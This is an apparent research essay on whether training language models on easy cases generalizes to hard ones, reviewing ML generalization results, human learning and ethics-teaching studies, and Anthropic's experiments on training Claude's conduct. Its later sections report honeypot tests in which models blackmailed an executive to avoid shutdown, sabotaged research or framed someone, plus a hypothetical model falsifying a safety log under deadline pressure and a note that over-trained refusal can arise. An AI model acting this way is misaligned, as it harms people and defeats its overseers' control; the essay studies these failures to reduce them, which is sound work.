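*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) has such a measure for a medical vocabulary in which each term has an identifying code. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on the pairs of terms and codes, it learned every term it already had some latent knowledge of by the tenth pass through the data, and was still learning other terms in the twentieth. This supports the idea that fine-tuning works best on what a model partly knows, though the terms were easy or hard only in the sense that the model had or lacked latent knowledge of them.

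*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) demonstrates elicitation in a small model whose training data the researchers controlled. They pretrained it on facts about various subjects, with grammatical cues that signalled which kind of fact came next. The model learned the facts, but it did poorly when it had to infer from a list of examples which kind of fact a question was about. After fine-tuning on such lists for half of the subjects, it performed well on the other half too. The fine-tuning data didn't contain the facts about the other half, so the model must have retained them from pretraining.

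### Networks with nothing to elicit

Elicitation can't explain success in a network that had no pretraining. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration that such a network can learn to solve hard problems from easy ones alone. It used recurrent networks, which pass a problem through the same block of layers repeatedly. In one task, the networks had to report, at each digit in a string of 0s and 1s, whether the number of 1s so far was odd, so that 1001 becomes 1110. Networks trained only on 32-digit strings got 25% to 35% of 40-digit strings right when they ran for about as many passes as in training, and over 90% right when they ran for more.

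The same networks trained on small mazes solved about half of the larger ones, and over 70% with five extra passes. Ordinary networks of comparable depth did worse, and they can't run for longer. On the strings, one recurrent network settled the digits in order from the beginning, much as a person keeping count would. A longer string only requires repeating the same step more times, so the network could learn everything it needed from short strings.

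Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, took a different approach. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to add numbers of up to 16 digits. The model then answered 50,000 problems with 17 digits and trained on its own answers, then did the same with 18 digits, and so on. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although nobody had given it a correct answer to any sum longer than 16 digits. (The numbers were written backwards, which makes addition easier for a transformer.)

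This works only if the model can already solve problems slightly harder than those it trained on, and if its mistakes don't build up. In multiplication they did build up, and a model that started with numbers of up to five digits got only 13.7% of six-by-six-digit problems right after seven rounds. Lee and colleagues then trained five models separately and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. On problems with five-digit and six-digit numbers, this raised the accuracy of the training answers from 31% to 93.3%. When the researchers also removed suspiciously short answers, the models learned to multiply nine-digit numbers almost perfectly.

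People supplied correct answers only for easy problems, but the model also practised on hard ones. The experiment therefore supports leaving out the answers to hard cases, but not leaving out the cases themselves. Its method for catching mistakes, a vote among separately trained models, may also transfer badly to ethics. Voting works in arithmetic because the models tend to make different mistakes. Five models that learned from the same easy moral cases might all make the same mistake about a harder one, and the vote would then fail to catch it.

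### When hard examples must come last

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, prove that hard examples alone can be nearly useless. Their task generalizes questions like this one: John plays quarterback and the football game is on Sunday, so when does John play? The prompt contains most of the links, but the model has to know already that a quarterback plays football. In the mathematical version, the model follows a chain of lookups:

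$$f(x) = (\sigma_k \circ \pi_k \circ \cdots \circ \sigma_1 \circ \pi_1)(x)$$

The starting item $x$ is one of $N$ possibilities. Each $\pi$ is a hidden lookup table that stays the same throughout training, so the model has to learn it, and each $\sigma$ is a table in the prompt. The number of rounds, $k$, sets the difficulty.

The negative result covers statistical query learners, which learn from averages over many examples and are a standard stand-in for gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. If such a learner trains only on chains of the full length, the number of examples or computing steps it needs grows exponentially with $k$. A learner with unlimited computing power could identify the hidden tables from a number of examples roughly proportional to $N$ times $k$, so the examples contain enough information. But a partly correct guess about the tables barely improves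 predictions on a long chain, which gives a learner that improves gradually almost no guidance.

Adding easy examples removes the problem. Wang and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer needs far fewer examples to learn the task if it trains on chains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $k$ rounds. The number of examples then grows only as a power of $N$ and $k$, whether the chains come in order of length or mixed together. In an experiment, a standard transformer learned four-round chains from a mixture of one-, two- and four-round examples, but not from four-round examples alone.

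Both successful methods include the hard examples, and the proof indicates why this network needs them. Each layer learns to join two shorter chains computed by the layer below. The layer that computes the longest chains gets no training signal until those chains appear in the training data, so a network trained only on shorter chains could learn every hidden table and still be unable to compute the longest ones. Recurrent networks may avoid this problem because they reuse the same layers for every step.

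Research on learning from a model's own scored attempts also treats easy problems as a first stage. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes a relay effect in reinforcement learning, in which progress on easier problems makes the next harder ones learnable. The effect depends on moderate steps in difficulty, and large gaps lead to long periods without progress. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which moving from easy to hard problems has a better performance guarantee than training on a fixed mixture. The steps must again be moderate, there must be enough questions, and the starting model must succeed neither too rarely nor too often. The guarantee only sets a theoretical minimum for performance, so a better guarantee doesn't ensure a better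 result.

### When no number of easy examples is enough

The short strings in the recurrent networks' training followed the same rule as the long ones, but many other rules also fit short strings. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) studies how long training strings must be to guarantee that any two different rules of a given size disagree on at least one of them. Take two rules for strings made of the letters a and b. One accepts strings that start with an a and have a b somewhere later. The other also requires another a after that b. Both rules reject every one-letter string, so no number of one-letter examples can tell them apart. The string "ab" can, because only the first rule accepts it.

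Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, prove that for transformers with limited numerical precision, there is a threshold length such that two networks that agree on every string up to that length also agree on all longer strings. If all the training strings are shorter than the threshold, the theorem gives no guarantee, however many strings there are.

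Slightly longer training strings can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. With a two-letter alphabet and a threshold of 10, Henry and colleagues' bound requires about 600 times as many random strings of up to 10 letters as of up to 20. About one string in a thousand is certain to be informative at length 10, compared with more than half at length 20.

The threshold may be impractically high. For transformers with limited precision, Yang and colleagues show that the necessary length can grow exponentially with the size of the rule. For transformers whose precision grows with the input, they prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) is more hopeful, showing that a transformer can generalize to long inputs when its internal behaviour on them can be simulated by its behaviour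 on short ones. In all of these results, easy examples are enough when they include every kind of behaviour that matters in the hard ones.

### Honesty and kindness in two dimensions

Moral rules can also agree on every easy case. Suppose a model has to choose between two replies, A and B. Let $x_H$ be how much more honest A is than B, and let $x_K$ be how much kinder it is, with negative numbers where B does better. The model calculates a score

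$$S = w_H x_H + w_K x_K$$

and chooses A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. The two weights, neither of which is below zero, determine how much honesty and kindness count. They are what the model has to learn.

In the easy cases, the honest reply is also the kind one. Giving a lost visitor the right directions instead of the wrong ones might have $x_H = 2$ and $x_K = 1$. Spreading a false rumour about a colleague, compared with saying nothing, might have $x_H = -1$ and $x_K = -3$. The rule "be honest" has weights of 1 and 0, so it scores these cases 2 and −1. "Be kind" has weights of 0 and 1, which give 1 and −3. Equal weights of 1 give 3 and −4. All three rules give the directions a positive score and the rumour a negative one, and so does any other weighting, so adding more cases like these would not distinguish between the rules, however many were added.

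Suppose a friend asks whether the wedding speech he gave last night was any good, and it wasn't. If the honest reply has $x_H = 2$ and $x_K = -1$, its score is $2w_H - w_K$, so it wins when the ratio $r = w_K / w_H$ is below 2. If the developer labels that reply as correct, $r$ must be below 2. Then an aunt asks whether her nephew likes the jumper she spent all winter knitting, and he doesn't. The honest reply has $x_H = 1$ and $x_K = -3$, so if the developer prefers the kind reply, $r$ must be above 1/3. The easy cases allowed any ratio from zero to infinity, and these two conflicts narrow it to between 1/3 and 2.

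Cases in which the two sides nearly balance are the most informative. Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, proves a related result for linear scores with many features. When examples far outnumber features, the best training set contains only cases close to the boundary between the two answers, and about twice as many of them as there are features. When examples are scarce, the best training set is roughly the easiest half. The proof assumes that every label is correct and that the developer can tell which cases lie near the boundary. In ethics, people are most likely to dispute the labels of cases near the boundary.

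A model can still learn to recognise values from cases in which they agree. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) explains how a strong model can learn difficult patterns from a weak model's labels. The weak model correctly labels examples that contain both an easy and a difficult pattern, and the strong model learns the difficult pattern from them. It can then handle examples that contain only the difficult pattern. In the same way, a model might learn to recognise subtle unkindness from cases where an obvious lie accompanies it, and later notice it when nobody is lying. But the model wouldn't learn from those cases what to do when avoiding unkindness requires a lie.

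### How pretraining can choose between the rules

A model pretrained on human writing starts with some ratios more likely than others. Suppose it might follow any of four rules, with the probabilities in the table. In some of the easy cases, a lie would benefit the speaker, and the correct reply is both honest and kind.

| Rule | After pretraining | After easy cases | The speech | The jumper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
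| weigh both equally | 45% | 82% | honest reply | kind reply |
| honesty only | 5% | 9% | honest reply | honest reply |
| kindness only | 5% | 9% | kind reply | kind reply |
| whatever benefits the speaker | 45% | 0% | | |

The easy cases eliminate the selfish rule, which gets some of them wrong. The other three rules predict every easy case correctly, so Bayes' theorem keeps their probabilities in the same ratio, 9 to 1 to 1, and scales them up to total 100%. Without having trained on either conflict, the model now has a 91% chance of agreeing with the developer on each, by giving the honest reply about the speech and the kind reply about the jumper.

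This is how elicitation could work for values. Training on easy cases elicits decency, and pretraining supplies the balance between honesty and kindness. But the easy cases can't correct that balance if it's wrong. If we swap the starting probabilities of "weigh both equally" and "kindness only", the same training produces a model that flatters the friend 82% of the time. It would still get every training case right, so the developer would have to test it on conflicts to find the problem. The developer could then train it on some of those conflicts, or state the intended balance in words, which would work if the model understands the statement and applies it.

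### Three conditions for easy training to suffice

Together, these results suggest three conditions under which easy cases are enough. Each corresponds to one of the claims within the deliberate-practice intuition.

1. **Knowledge.** The model already has the knowledge and skills that hard cases require. If it does, it can work out the answers without practising on hard cases, contrary to the claim about ability.
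2. **A single rule.** One rule governs both easy and hard cases, and the easy cases, together with the prior from pretraining, single it out. If so, the model doesn't need to see conflicts to learn how much each value counts, contrary to the claim about weighing.
3. **No opposing pull.** Nothing in the hard cases pulls against acting on the rule. If so, the model has no pressure to resist, and the claim about holding firm doesn't apply.

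The knowledge condition is slightly too strict, since the recurrent networks learned their skill from the easy problems themselves. The condition must also cover more than facts, because Wang's network shows that a model can have every fact a hard case requires and still be unable to combine them. A large pretrained model probably has most of what it needs for ethical cases, except where the harm depends on specialist knowledge, such as how two drugs interact.

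The condition about a single rule is harder to check. The score above assumes the same ratio between honesty and kindness in every case. Kindness may reasonably count for more with a dying patient than with a colleague who wants feedback on a draft, and plain cases might never reveal the difference. Training only on plain cases can also make a model too cautious. If every request it trained on was either obviously dangerous or obviously innocent, a rule that refuses everything in between fits the training data perfectly.

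We can express the last condition by adding a term to the score:

$$S = w_H x_H + w_K x_K + w_P x_P$$

Here $x_P$ is how strongly the situation favours A for reasons that should not count, such as a deadline, and $w_P$ is how much weight the model gives those reasons. Suppose that leaving the safety log alone has $x_H = 3$, $x_K = 0$ and $x_P = -4$, because it means missing the deadline. With $w_H = 1$ and $w_P = 0.5$, the score is 1 and the model leaves the log alone. With $w_P = 1$ instead, the score is −1 and the model falsifies it. In a quiz about the same log, there is no deadline, so $x_P = 0$. Both models score 3 and answer that falsifying the log is wrong, including the one that would falsify it to meet the deadline.

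If $x_P$ is zero in every training case, training does not determine $w_P$, just as the easy cases did not determine the ratio between honesty and kindness. Pretraining could in principle set $w_P$ close to zero, but human writing also describes many people who give in to deadline pressure.

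## Studies of human learners

The deliberate-practice intuition began as a claim about people, and psychologists have tested parts of it. The fifth premise of the challenge to hard-case training is that the human evidence is weaker than the tradition suggests, or depends on features of human learners that models lack.

### What Ericsson meant by deliberate practice

*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) lists the conditions under which practice improves performance most. The learner has to pay attention and try to improve. The task should suit what the learner already knows, so that they can understand it after a short explanation. The learner should get immediate feedback and repeat the same task or similar ones. Ideally, a teacher diagnoses the learner's mistakes and decides when to move on to something harder.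 Ericsson and colleagues called the exercises that a teacher designs for a student to do between lessons "deliberate practice".

They contrast it with work, where mistakes are costly and people stick to methods they trust. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may face 5 to 15 pitches, of which one or two might test a particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, the batter can face several hundred. This is also a good argument for hard-case training in ethics, since ordinary life rarely presents the situations in which a given person is likely to go wrong. The same is probably true of a model's ordinary use.

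Summaries of the theory often say that tasks should be just beyond the learner's current ability. The 1993 conditions are more about whether a task suits the learner than how difficult it is, but *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) describes students working towards a level of performance that they can't reach at first. In both accounts, difficulty is relative to the learner. A beginner on the violin can practise deliberately on pieces that every professional finds easy, and a good teacher would choose such pieces before the Tchaikovsky concerto.

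To test it, Ericsson and colleagues interviewed 30 violin students at the Music Academy of West Berlin. Professors had picked out ten as possible international soloists. Another ten were good students in the same department, and ten were training to be music teachers. Each student estimated their weekly hours of solo practice for every year since they took up the violin. By the age of 18, the possible soloists had practised for 7,410 hours on average, the good students for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. Ten members of leading Berlin orchestras averaged 7,336 hours by the same age.

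The order is striking, but the students estimated their hours from memory. When they kept a diary for a week, they recorded about five hours less practice than they had estimated, though the error was similar in all three groups. The researchers also did not design the study to rule out the possibility that talent might itself lead students to practise more. They recorded how long the students practised but not how hard the music was.

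### How much practice explains

In *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014), the psychologists Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined the results of 88 studies, with over 11,000 participants in total according to *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* (Macnamara, 2016). They asked how much of the variation in people's performance is associated with variation in how much they have practised. If the figure were 100%, someone's hours of practice would exactly predict their performance.

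The researchers later published a correction, the *Corrigendum* (2018), which changed the figures slightly. The overall figure had been 12%, as Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014) reported. The corrected figures below come from Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*

| Field | First published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
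| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 12% | 14% |

A figure of 14% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, which is substantial by the standards of psychology but far too small to support the claim that practice largely accounts for differences between people. Hambrick and colleagues put the figure at only 1% among elite athletes.

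These numbers are weaker evidence about the intuition than they seem. Hambrick and colleagues describe a study of 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club, in which those who became masters reported needing from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of practice. Something other than practice must explain why one player needed nearly eight times as much as another. But every master in the sample reported thousands of hours. Hambrick and colleagues consider it uncontroversial that people need training to become experts and that training can produce enormous gains. They disagree with Ericsson about why some people end up better than others, whereas a developer wants to know what a given learner needs in order to improve.

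Ericsson and Harwell reply that the meta-analysis counted activities that don't qualify as deliberate practice, such as competitions. After excluding studies that didn't meet their criteria, they estimate that practice explains 29% of the variation, or 61% after correcting for unreliable measurements. The 61% figure depends heavily on how unreliable the measurements are.

Hambrick and colleagues answer that Ericsson has kept changing the definition, sometimes requiring a teacher to design the practice and sometimes letting performers design their own. In an earlier reply, Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several of his own that he had previously cited as evidence for deliberate practice. That is a serious inconsistency, though the narrow definition might still be more useful.

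The low figure for professions would be discouraging for ethics if living morally is more like doing a job than taking violin lessons. Ericsson argues in a later handbook chapter that doing routine work proficiently may bring no further improvement. This could explain the low figure if the studies of professions mostly counted ordinary experience as practice.

Both sides in this dispute count hours, but choosing between easy and hard training cases requires experiments that vary the difficulty of the material.

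### Easy first or hard first

*Task difficulty and the specificity of perceptual learning*, an influential 1997 paper by the neuroscientists Merav Ahissar and Shaul Hochstein, describes an experiment in which people were trained to spot a line tilted differently from the lines around it. Improvement from easy training carried over to new angles and positions, while improvement from hard training was more specific to the ones people had practised. People trained on hard displays began to learn only after a single long look at an easy display.

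That single look resembles elicitation. But the easy training carried over to new positions and angles, which is different from carrying over to harder displays.

Much of the other research compares the order in which learners see easy and hard items. *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images* (Roads, Xu and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies in which learners who moved from easy to hard items did better on new items than learners who saw only hard items or moved from hard to easy. Researchers have found this effect in dogs, pigeons and rats as well as people. A gradual increase in difficulty works better than a sudden one.

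In some tasks, however, people learn better when they start with hard examples. Spiering and Ashby had people sort striped patterns into two categories that depended on both the width and the angle of the stripes. Those who began with hard patterns learned faster and did better on new ones. The proposed explanation is that a simple rule about width or angle alone works well enough on easy patterns, while people who start with hard ones quickly find that it fails. The order made no difference for categories that follow a rule people can put into words. A later study of how people learn sound categories, *Procedural-Memory, Working-Memory, and Declarative-Memory Skills Are Each Associated With Dimensional Integration*, applied the hard-first method by opening each training session with sounds near the category boundary, to encourage listeners to combine two cues.

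The simple rules about width and angle are the human counterparts of "be honest" and "be kind", which can be told apart only when they conflict. The finding about rules people can state somewhat supports telling a model in words what balance between honesty and kindness is intended.

Roads and colleagues ran their own comparison, in which 62 undergraduates with no medical training learned to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless skin marks. The researchers first graded the difficulty of the images by asking 112 other people which ones looked alike. An image was easy if it mostly resembled others of its own kind, and hard if it resembled the other kind. Half the students trained on easy images, then medium, then hard, and the other half trained in reverse order. The students completed 384 trials on 96 images, with feedback after each answer, and then took a test on 48 new images.

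Neither order produced better results on that test, despite the paper's title. The students who started with easy images did better halfway through, when both groups were working on the same medium images. Two weeks later, they had also forgotten less about easy and medium images, but not about hard ones. The researchers chose the number of students to detect a large difference, so the test could have missed a modest one.

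An experiment like this has a more basic limitation for a developer who wants to leave hard cases out altogether, because both groups trained on the same hard images and only the timing differed.

### Training people only on clear cases

Giguère and Love (2013) trained people to predict the winners of baseball games. Some learned from actual results, and others from results altered to fit the general pattern, which removed the confusing cases. According to Medical Xpress (2013), the second group predicted winners significantly better, even though some of the results it had learned from were false. It did about as well as a computer model optimized for the task.

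The explanation is in the paper's abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted in *Training Baggage Screeners* (2013). People making an uncertain decision recall a small and partly random set of relevant memories, which adds noise that no amount of training can remove. Suppose one team beats another 70% of the time. Always picking the stronger team is the best policy, and it is right 70% of the time. Someone who recalls a single past game and picks its winner will choose the stronger team only 70% of the time, and so will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Recalling three games and going with the majority raises this to about 61%. But if the stronger team won every game in training, any game the person recalls will lead them to pick the stronger team, and they will be right 70% of the time.

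In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, Patil, Kopeć and colleagues worked out the best training examples for learners with different memory capacities. Their simulated learners each saw 20 training examples and had to sort items on a line from 0 to 1 into two categories divided at 0.5. The table shows their error rates on a test covering the whole range.

| Simulated learner | Examples far from the boundary | Examples close to it | Random examples |
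|---|---|---|---|
| Limited memory | 24.5% | 39.7% | 33.2% |
| Near-unlimited memory | 21.6% | 21.6% | 26.2% |

The learner with limited memory needed clear examples because it confused nearby examples from opposite sides. For the other learner, whose capacity Patil and colleagues compare to that of most machine learning systems, easy and hard examples worked equally well. Both gave the lowest possible error rate, which was above zero because some test items had unpredictable answers. Real people learned best from the examples chosen for the learner with limited memory.

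The result for near-unlimited memory supports easy training, but it depends on a teacher who knows where the boundary is. This learner in effect draws its boundary halfway between the closest examples on either side. Examples at 0.1 and 0.9 put it at 0.5, just as examples at 0.49 and 0.51 would. A teacher who knew only that 0.1 belonged on one side and 0.7 on the other would put it at 0.4, and the learner would misclassify every item between 0.4 and the true boundary at 0.5. Correctly labelled examples near the boundary leave much less room for error, though in ethics people dispute those labels most.

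Hornsby and Love (2014), in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, tried the method on real medical images, teaching people to classify mammograms as normal or tumorous without altering any diagnoses. One group saw only images that had proved relatively clear-cut in an earlier study, and another saw a random mixture of easy, medium and hard ones. According to Roads and colleagues, the first group did better on new images of easy and medium difficulty, but neither kind of training helped with the hard ones.

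Of the human experiments described here, this one is closest to easy-to-hard generalization as researchers study it in models. It supports easy training in one respect, because leaving out the hard images improved results on the other images without worsening results on the hard ones. But learners did poorly on hard images whether or not their training included hard ones. Roads and colleagues suggest that the hard images are exceptions that look unlike typical members of their category, in which case studying typical members would do little to prepare learners for them.

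The training may also have been too short. *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* reports that novices learned to find fractures in pelvic X-rays. The more images they trained on, the better they did on new ones, and after several hundred trials the top five were about as accurate as qualified radiologists. Other kinds of X-ray take years to learn to read. Hard mammograms may start to help only in large numbers, as hard arithmetic problems did for the models that Liu and colleagues trained.

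### Teaching ethics with dilemmas

Ethics courses often teach students the way hard-case training would teach a model. Students learn the main moral theories, discuss dilemmas, and write papers about them. Researchers commonly measure the results with the Defining Issues Test, in which people read fictional dilemmas, choose a solution to each, and rank the considerations that matter most. Phillips-Garrett (2022), in *Moral Transformation, Identity, and Practice*, objects that many studies treat a higher score as proof that students have developed morally, when the test measures only their judgment.

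She finds little evidence that better judgment changes what students do. In studies she cites, most students reported that their improved reasoning did not affect their everyday choices. Another study found that people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas only very weakly predicted how they acted in real ones. Students may not notice gradual changes in themselves, so their reports aren't conclusive. Still, higher test scores are not evidence of better conduct in either students or models.

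Phillips-Garrett adapts a model by the psychologist James Rest, in which moral action requires sensitivity, judgment, motivation and character. For example, a woman hears someone insult a colleague with racist remarks. She recognizes that the remarks are racist, knows she should speak up and cares about doing so, but she says nothing because she isn't sure what to say and has no habit of intervening. A classroom debate about whether bystanders have a duty to intervene would not have helped her, since she already knew the answer.

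Phillips-Garrett proposes that students practise virtues rather than work through dilemmas. In her Character Project, they choose a virtue, plan how to practise it, and reflect on their progress over a semester. She thinks the extreme dilemmas in philosophy books are too remote from the decisions students face, which are less dramatic but no less important. Her approach supports Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just acts, but it gives no special place to acts that are hard to judge, and her bystander would, if anything, need practice in speaking up.

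Phillips-Garrett also describes a Stoic exercise in which people imagined themselves facing poverty, suffering and death, so that they would meet real hardship with acceptance instead of fear. This is perhaps the nearest human precedent for training a model on written scenarios about pressure, though her description doesn't establish how well the exercise worked.

In essays from the 1980s and 1990s, the American philosopher Christina Hoff Sommers argued that courses built around hard cases and public controversies give students the impression that ethics has no settled answers. She thought much of ethics is settled, including the wrongness of cruelty and the value of honesty, and that teachers should begin there. Sommers goes further than Pincoffs because she claims that dilemmas can do harm by weakening a learner's confidence in plain cases.

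Sommers's claim could be tested, for example by comparing whether students cheat after discussing mostly dilemmas or mostly plain cases. Something similar can happen when models learn tasks unrelated to morality. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that a model learned nothing from the most ambiguous examples alone. That supports including plain cases, as Sommers recommends, but it doesn't support leaving out the hard ones.

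### What carries over to language models

Several of the reasons for giving people easy material come from human limitations. Bradley Love, quoted by Medical Xpress, contrasts people with machine systems because people rely on whichever memories come to mind. A language model trained on thousands of games doesn't have to base its prediction on just a few of them. Tidied results could even harm the model, because if the stronger team wins every game in the training data, it may learn to predict a result with certainty when that result is only 70% likely. This overconfidence does no harm when a person only has to name the winner, but it does when a model advises people on risks.

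Findings about morale and fatigue don't carry over to AI models either. Ericsson's violinists practised alone in sessions of about 80 minutes, and those who practised most also napped more. Roads and colleagues considered whether starting with hard images had discouraged their students, but the students improved steadily, which suggested it had not. Discouragement doesn't affect a model, though reinforcement learning does require some successful attempts.

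Ericsson's point that useful situations are rare applies much more directly to models. Like the dedicated pitcher, a developer can present hundreds of versions of a situation that tests one weakness, but the model lacks the reliable feedback that a batter gets from seeing where the ball goes.

The largest difference is in what learners already know. The students who studied skin marks had no medical training, so they had to learn the categories from the images alone. They were more like the small networks that learned to solve mazes than like a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. Their difficulty with unusual cases is therefore little evidence about a model whose pretraining data may have included thousands of such cases.

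Adults in an ethics course are a better comparison, because they already know most of what they need to judge ordinary moral questions. But they also have some twenty years of habits, formed by acting and living with the consequences, and a few hours of discussion a week may be too little to change them. So if discussing dilemmas doesn't change their conduct, that isn't necessarily a reason to avoid relying on written cases to shape a model.

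A pretrained model has read a great deal about conduct but hasn't practised any. It has no long-standing habits for the new training to overcome, although it may have picked up tendencies from the people it has read about. Fine-tuning also directly changes the weights that produce the model's actions, whereas a teacher can't directly change a student's habits. Written cases could therefore change a model's conduct far more than a seminar changes a student's. They could also produce a model that discusses the safety log correctly but falsifies it when facing a deadline. We can't use studies of violinists and undergraduates to predict which will happen.

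## Experiments that train a model's ethical conduct

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested whether training on written cases can change how a model behaves under pressure. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude on several kinds of text, then put them in staged situations where misbehaving would help them reach their goals. Training on conversations in which Claude advised people about their own dilemmas worked as well as training on examples of Claude behaving well in situations like the test, and took far less data.

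### Blackmail to avoid a shutdown

A honeypot evaluation is a staged scenario that gives a model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues used three, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In the blackmail scenario, the model is an agent that handles a company's email, with instructions to serve American interests. It reads in the emails that the company's new leadership has other priorities and will decommission it, and that Kyle, who is in charge of the shutdown, is having an affair.

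Anthropic described such a scenario in a 2025 post, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces. In one run, Claude threatened to tell an executive's wife and superiors about his affair. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

When a model chooses blackmail, its written reasoning often includes a passage like one that Kutasov and colleagues quote. The model writes that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", calls this "an ethical gray area", and goes ahead because being decommissioned would stop it from serving its goal. The failure is mainly one of disposition, because the model already knows that blackmail is wrong and chooses it anyway. The 2025 post also found that models were aware of ethical constraints but violated them when the stakes were high enough, even when their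 instructions explicitly prohibited the behaviour.

However, the model's judgment may not have been entirely sound. "Gray area" is a strange description of threatening to wreck a marriage. It could be an excuse or a mistake about how much the goal matters. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the reward model Anthropic used at the time was bad at selecting good responses to such scenarios. They suspect that, like Claude, it was poorly calibrated about how an AI should behave in them.

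Written reasoning may also leave out what led to an action. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Quoted reasoning will therefore be weaker evidence about newer models than it was about Claude 4.

### Why Claude's ordinary safety training was not enough

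Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations with a user in which the model had no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that, as a result, the model fell back on its pretraining in an unfamiliar kind of situation and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. In science fiction, many AIs behave badly at such moments.

A test with different names supports this explanation. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. The safety training seems to have shaped how the model behaves as one particular character, so its effect was weaker when the scenario assigned the model a different one.

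Kutasov and colleagues also considered whether another part of training had accidentally rewarded bad conduct. They now think this is unlikely to be the main cause, because further reinforcement learning improved even a baseline model that had not been trained on their new documents.

Claude 4's ordinary training is the closest thing here to a test of whether safety training on plain cases prepares a model for temptation, and the result was poor. But the honeypots differed from that training both by putting Claude under pressure and by making it an agent that used tools, and either change could have caused the failure. Not all of the earlier conversations were plain cases either, since some included attempts to trick the model into helping with harmful requests.

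### Ten thousand examples of good behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on situations like the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, an AI that inspects fishing boats is competing with a system that misses serious damage, and emails from the staff suggest sabotaging the other system. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts, after another model had filtered out any in which the AI took the unethical option.

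This training had surprisingly little effect. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on the three honeypots. Amounts of text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 22% |
| good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
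| more of the same, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

To add the ethical reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote responses. The most effective version described an AI that opposes deception, admits uncertainty, objects openly to unjust rules and leaves the final decision to humans. They deleted these instructions before training, so Claude learned to respond this way without being told to.

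The AI refuses the unethical option in both sets of transcripts but explains its refusal differently. Without the extra instructions, the boat inspector writes mostly about vessel safety and briefly declines to commit sabotage. With the instructions, an AI that could falsify performance data explains that this would be deceptive, accepts that the measure used to judge it is unfair, and plans to raise the problem through proper channels. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation in the response itself, since they had turned off the model's separate thinking stage for these datasets.

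The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset and got similar results, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the improvement. Including reasons in the examples therefore seems to matter a great deal. Stating the rule made a similar difference in *MetaLint*.

A low rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots did not guarantee good conduct elsewhere. Training on imitation honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of failures. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly on such scenarios, and it then almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experimental versions of Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

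### Advice about other people's dilemmas

In the most efficient dataset, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight, and Claude gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations did as well on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of imitation honeypots. The model trained on them also had the best overall score for misbehaviour on the automated audit. (The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives the honeypot rate after this training as zero, but a comparison later in the post implies about 1%.)

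In one randomly chosen conversation, the security architect for a regional power grid asks how far to raise a limit on automatic defences. Any defence that would affect more than 10% of the network currently needs human approval. The rule followed an automated response that cut power to 47,000 customers, but attackers now exploit the delay. Claude declines to name a number, because it doesn't know the grid and thinks the people responsible for it should decide. It suggests letting easily reversed defences run immediately, keeping human approval for anything that could cause serious disruption, and looking for ways to speed up approval.

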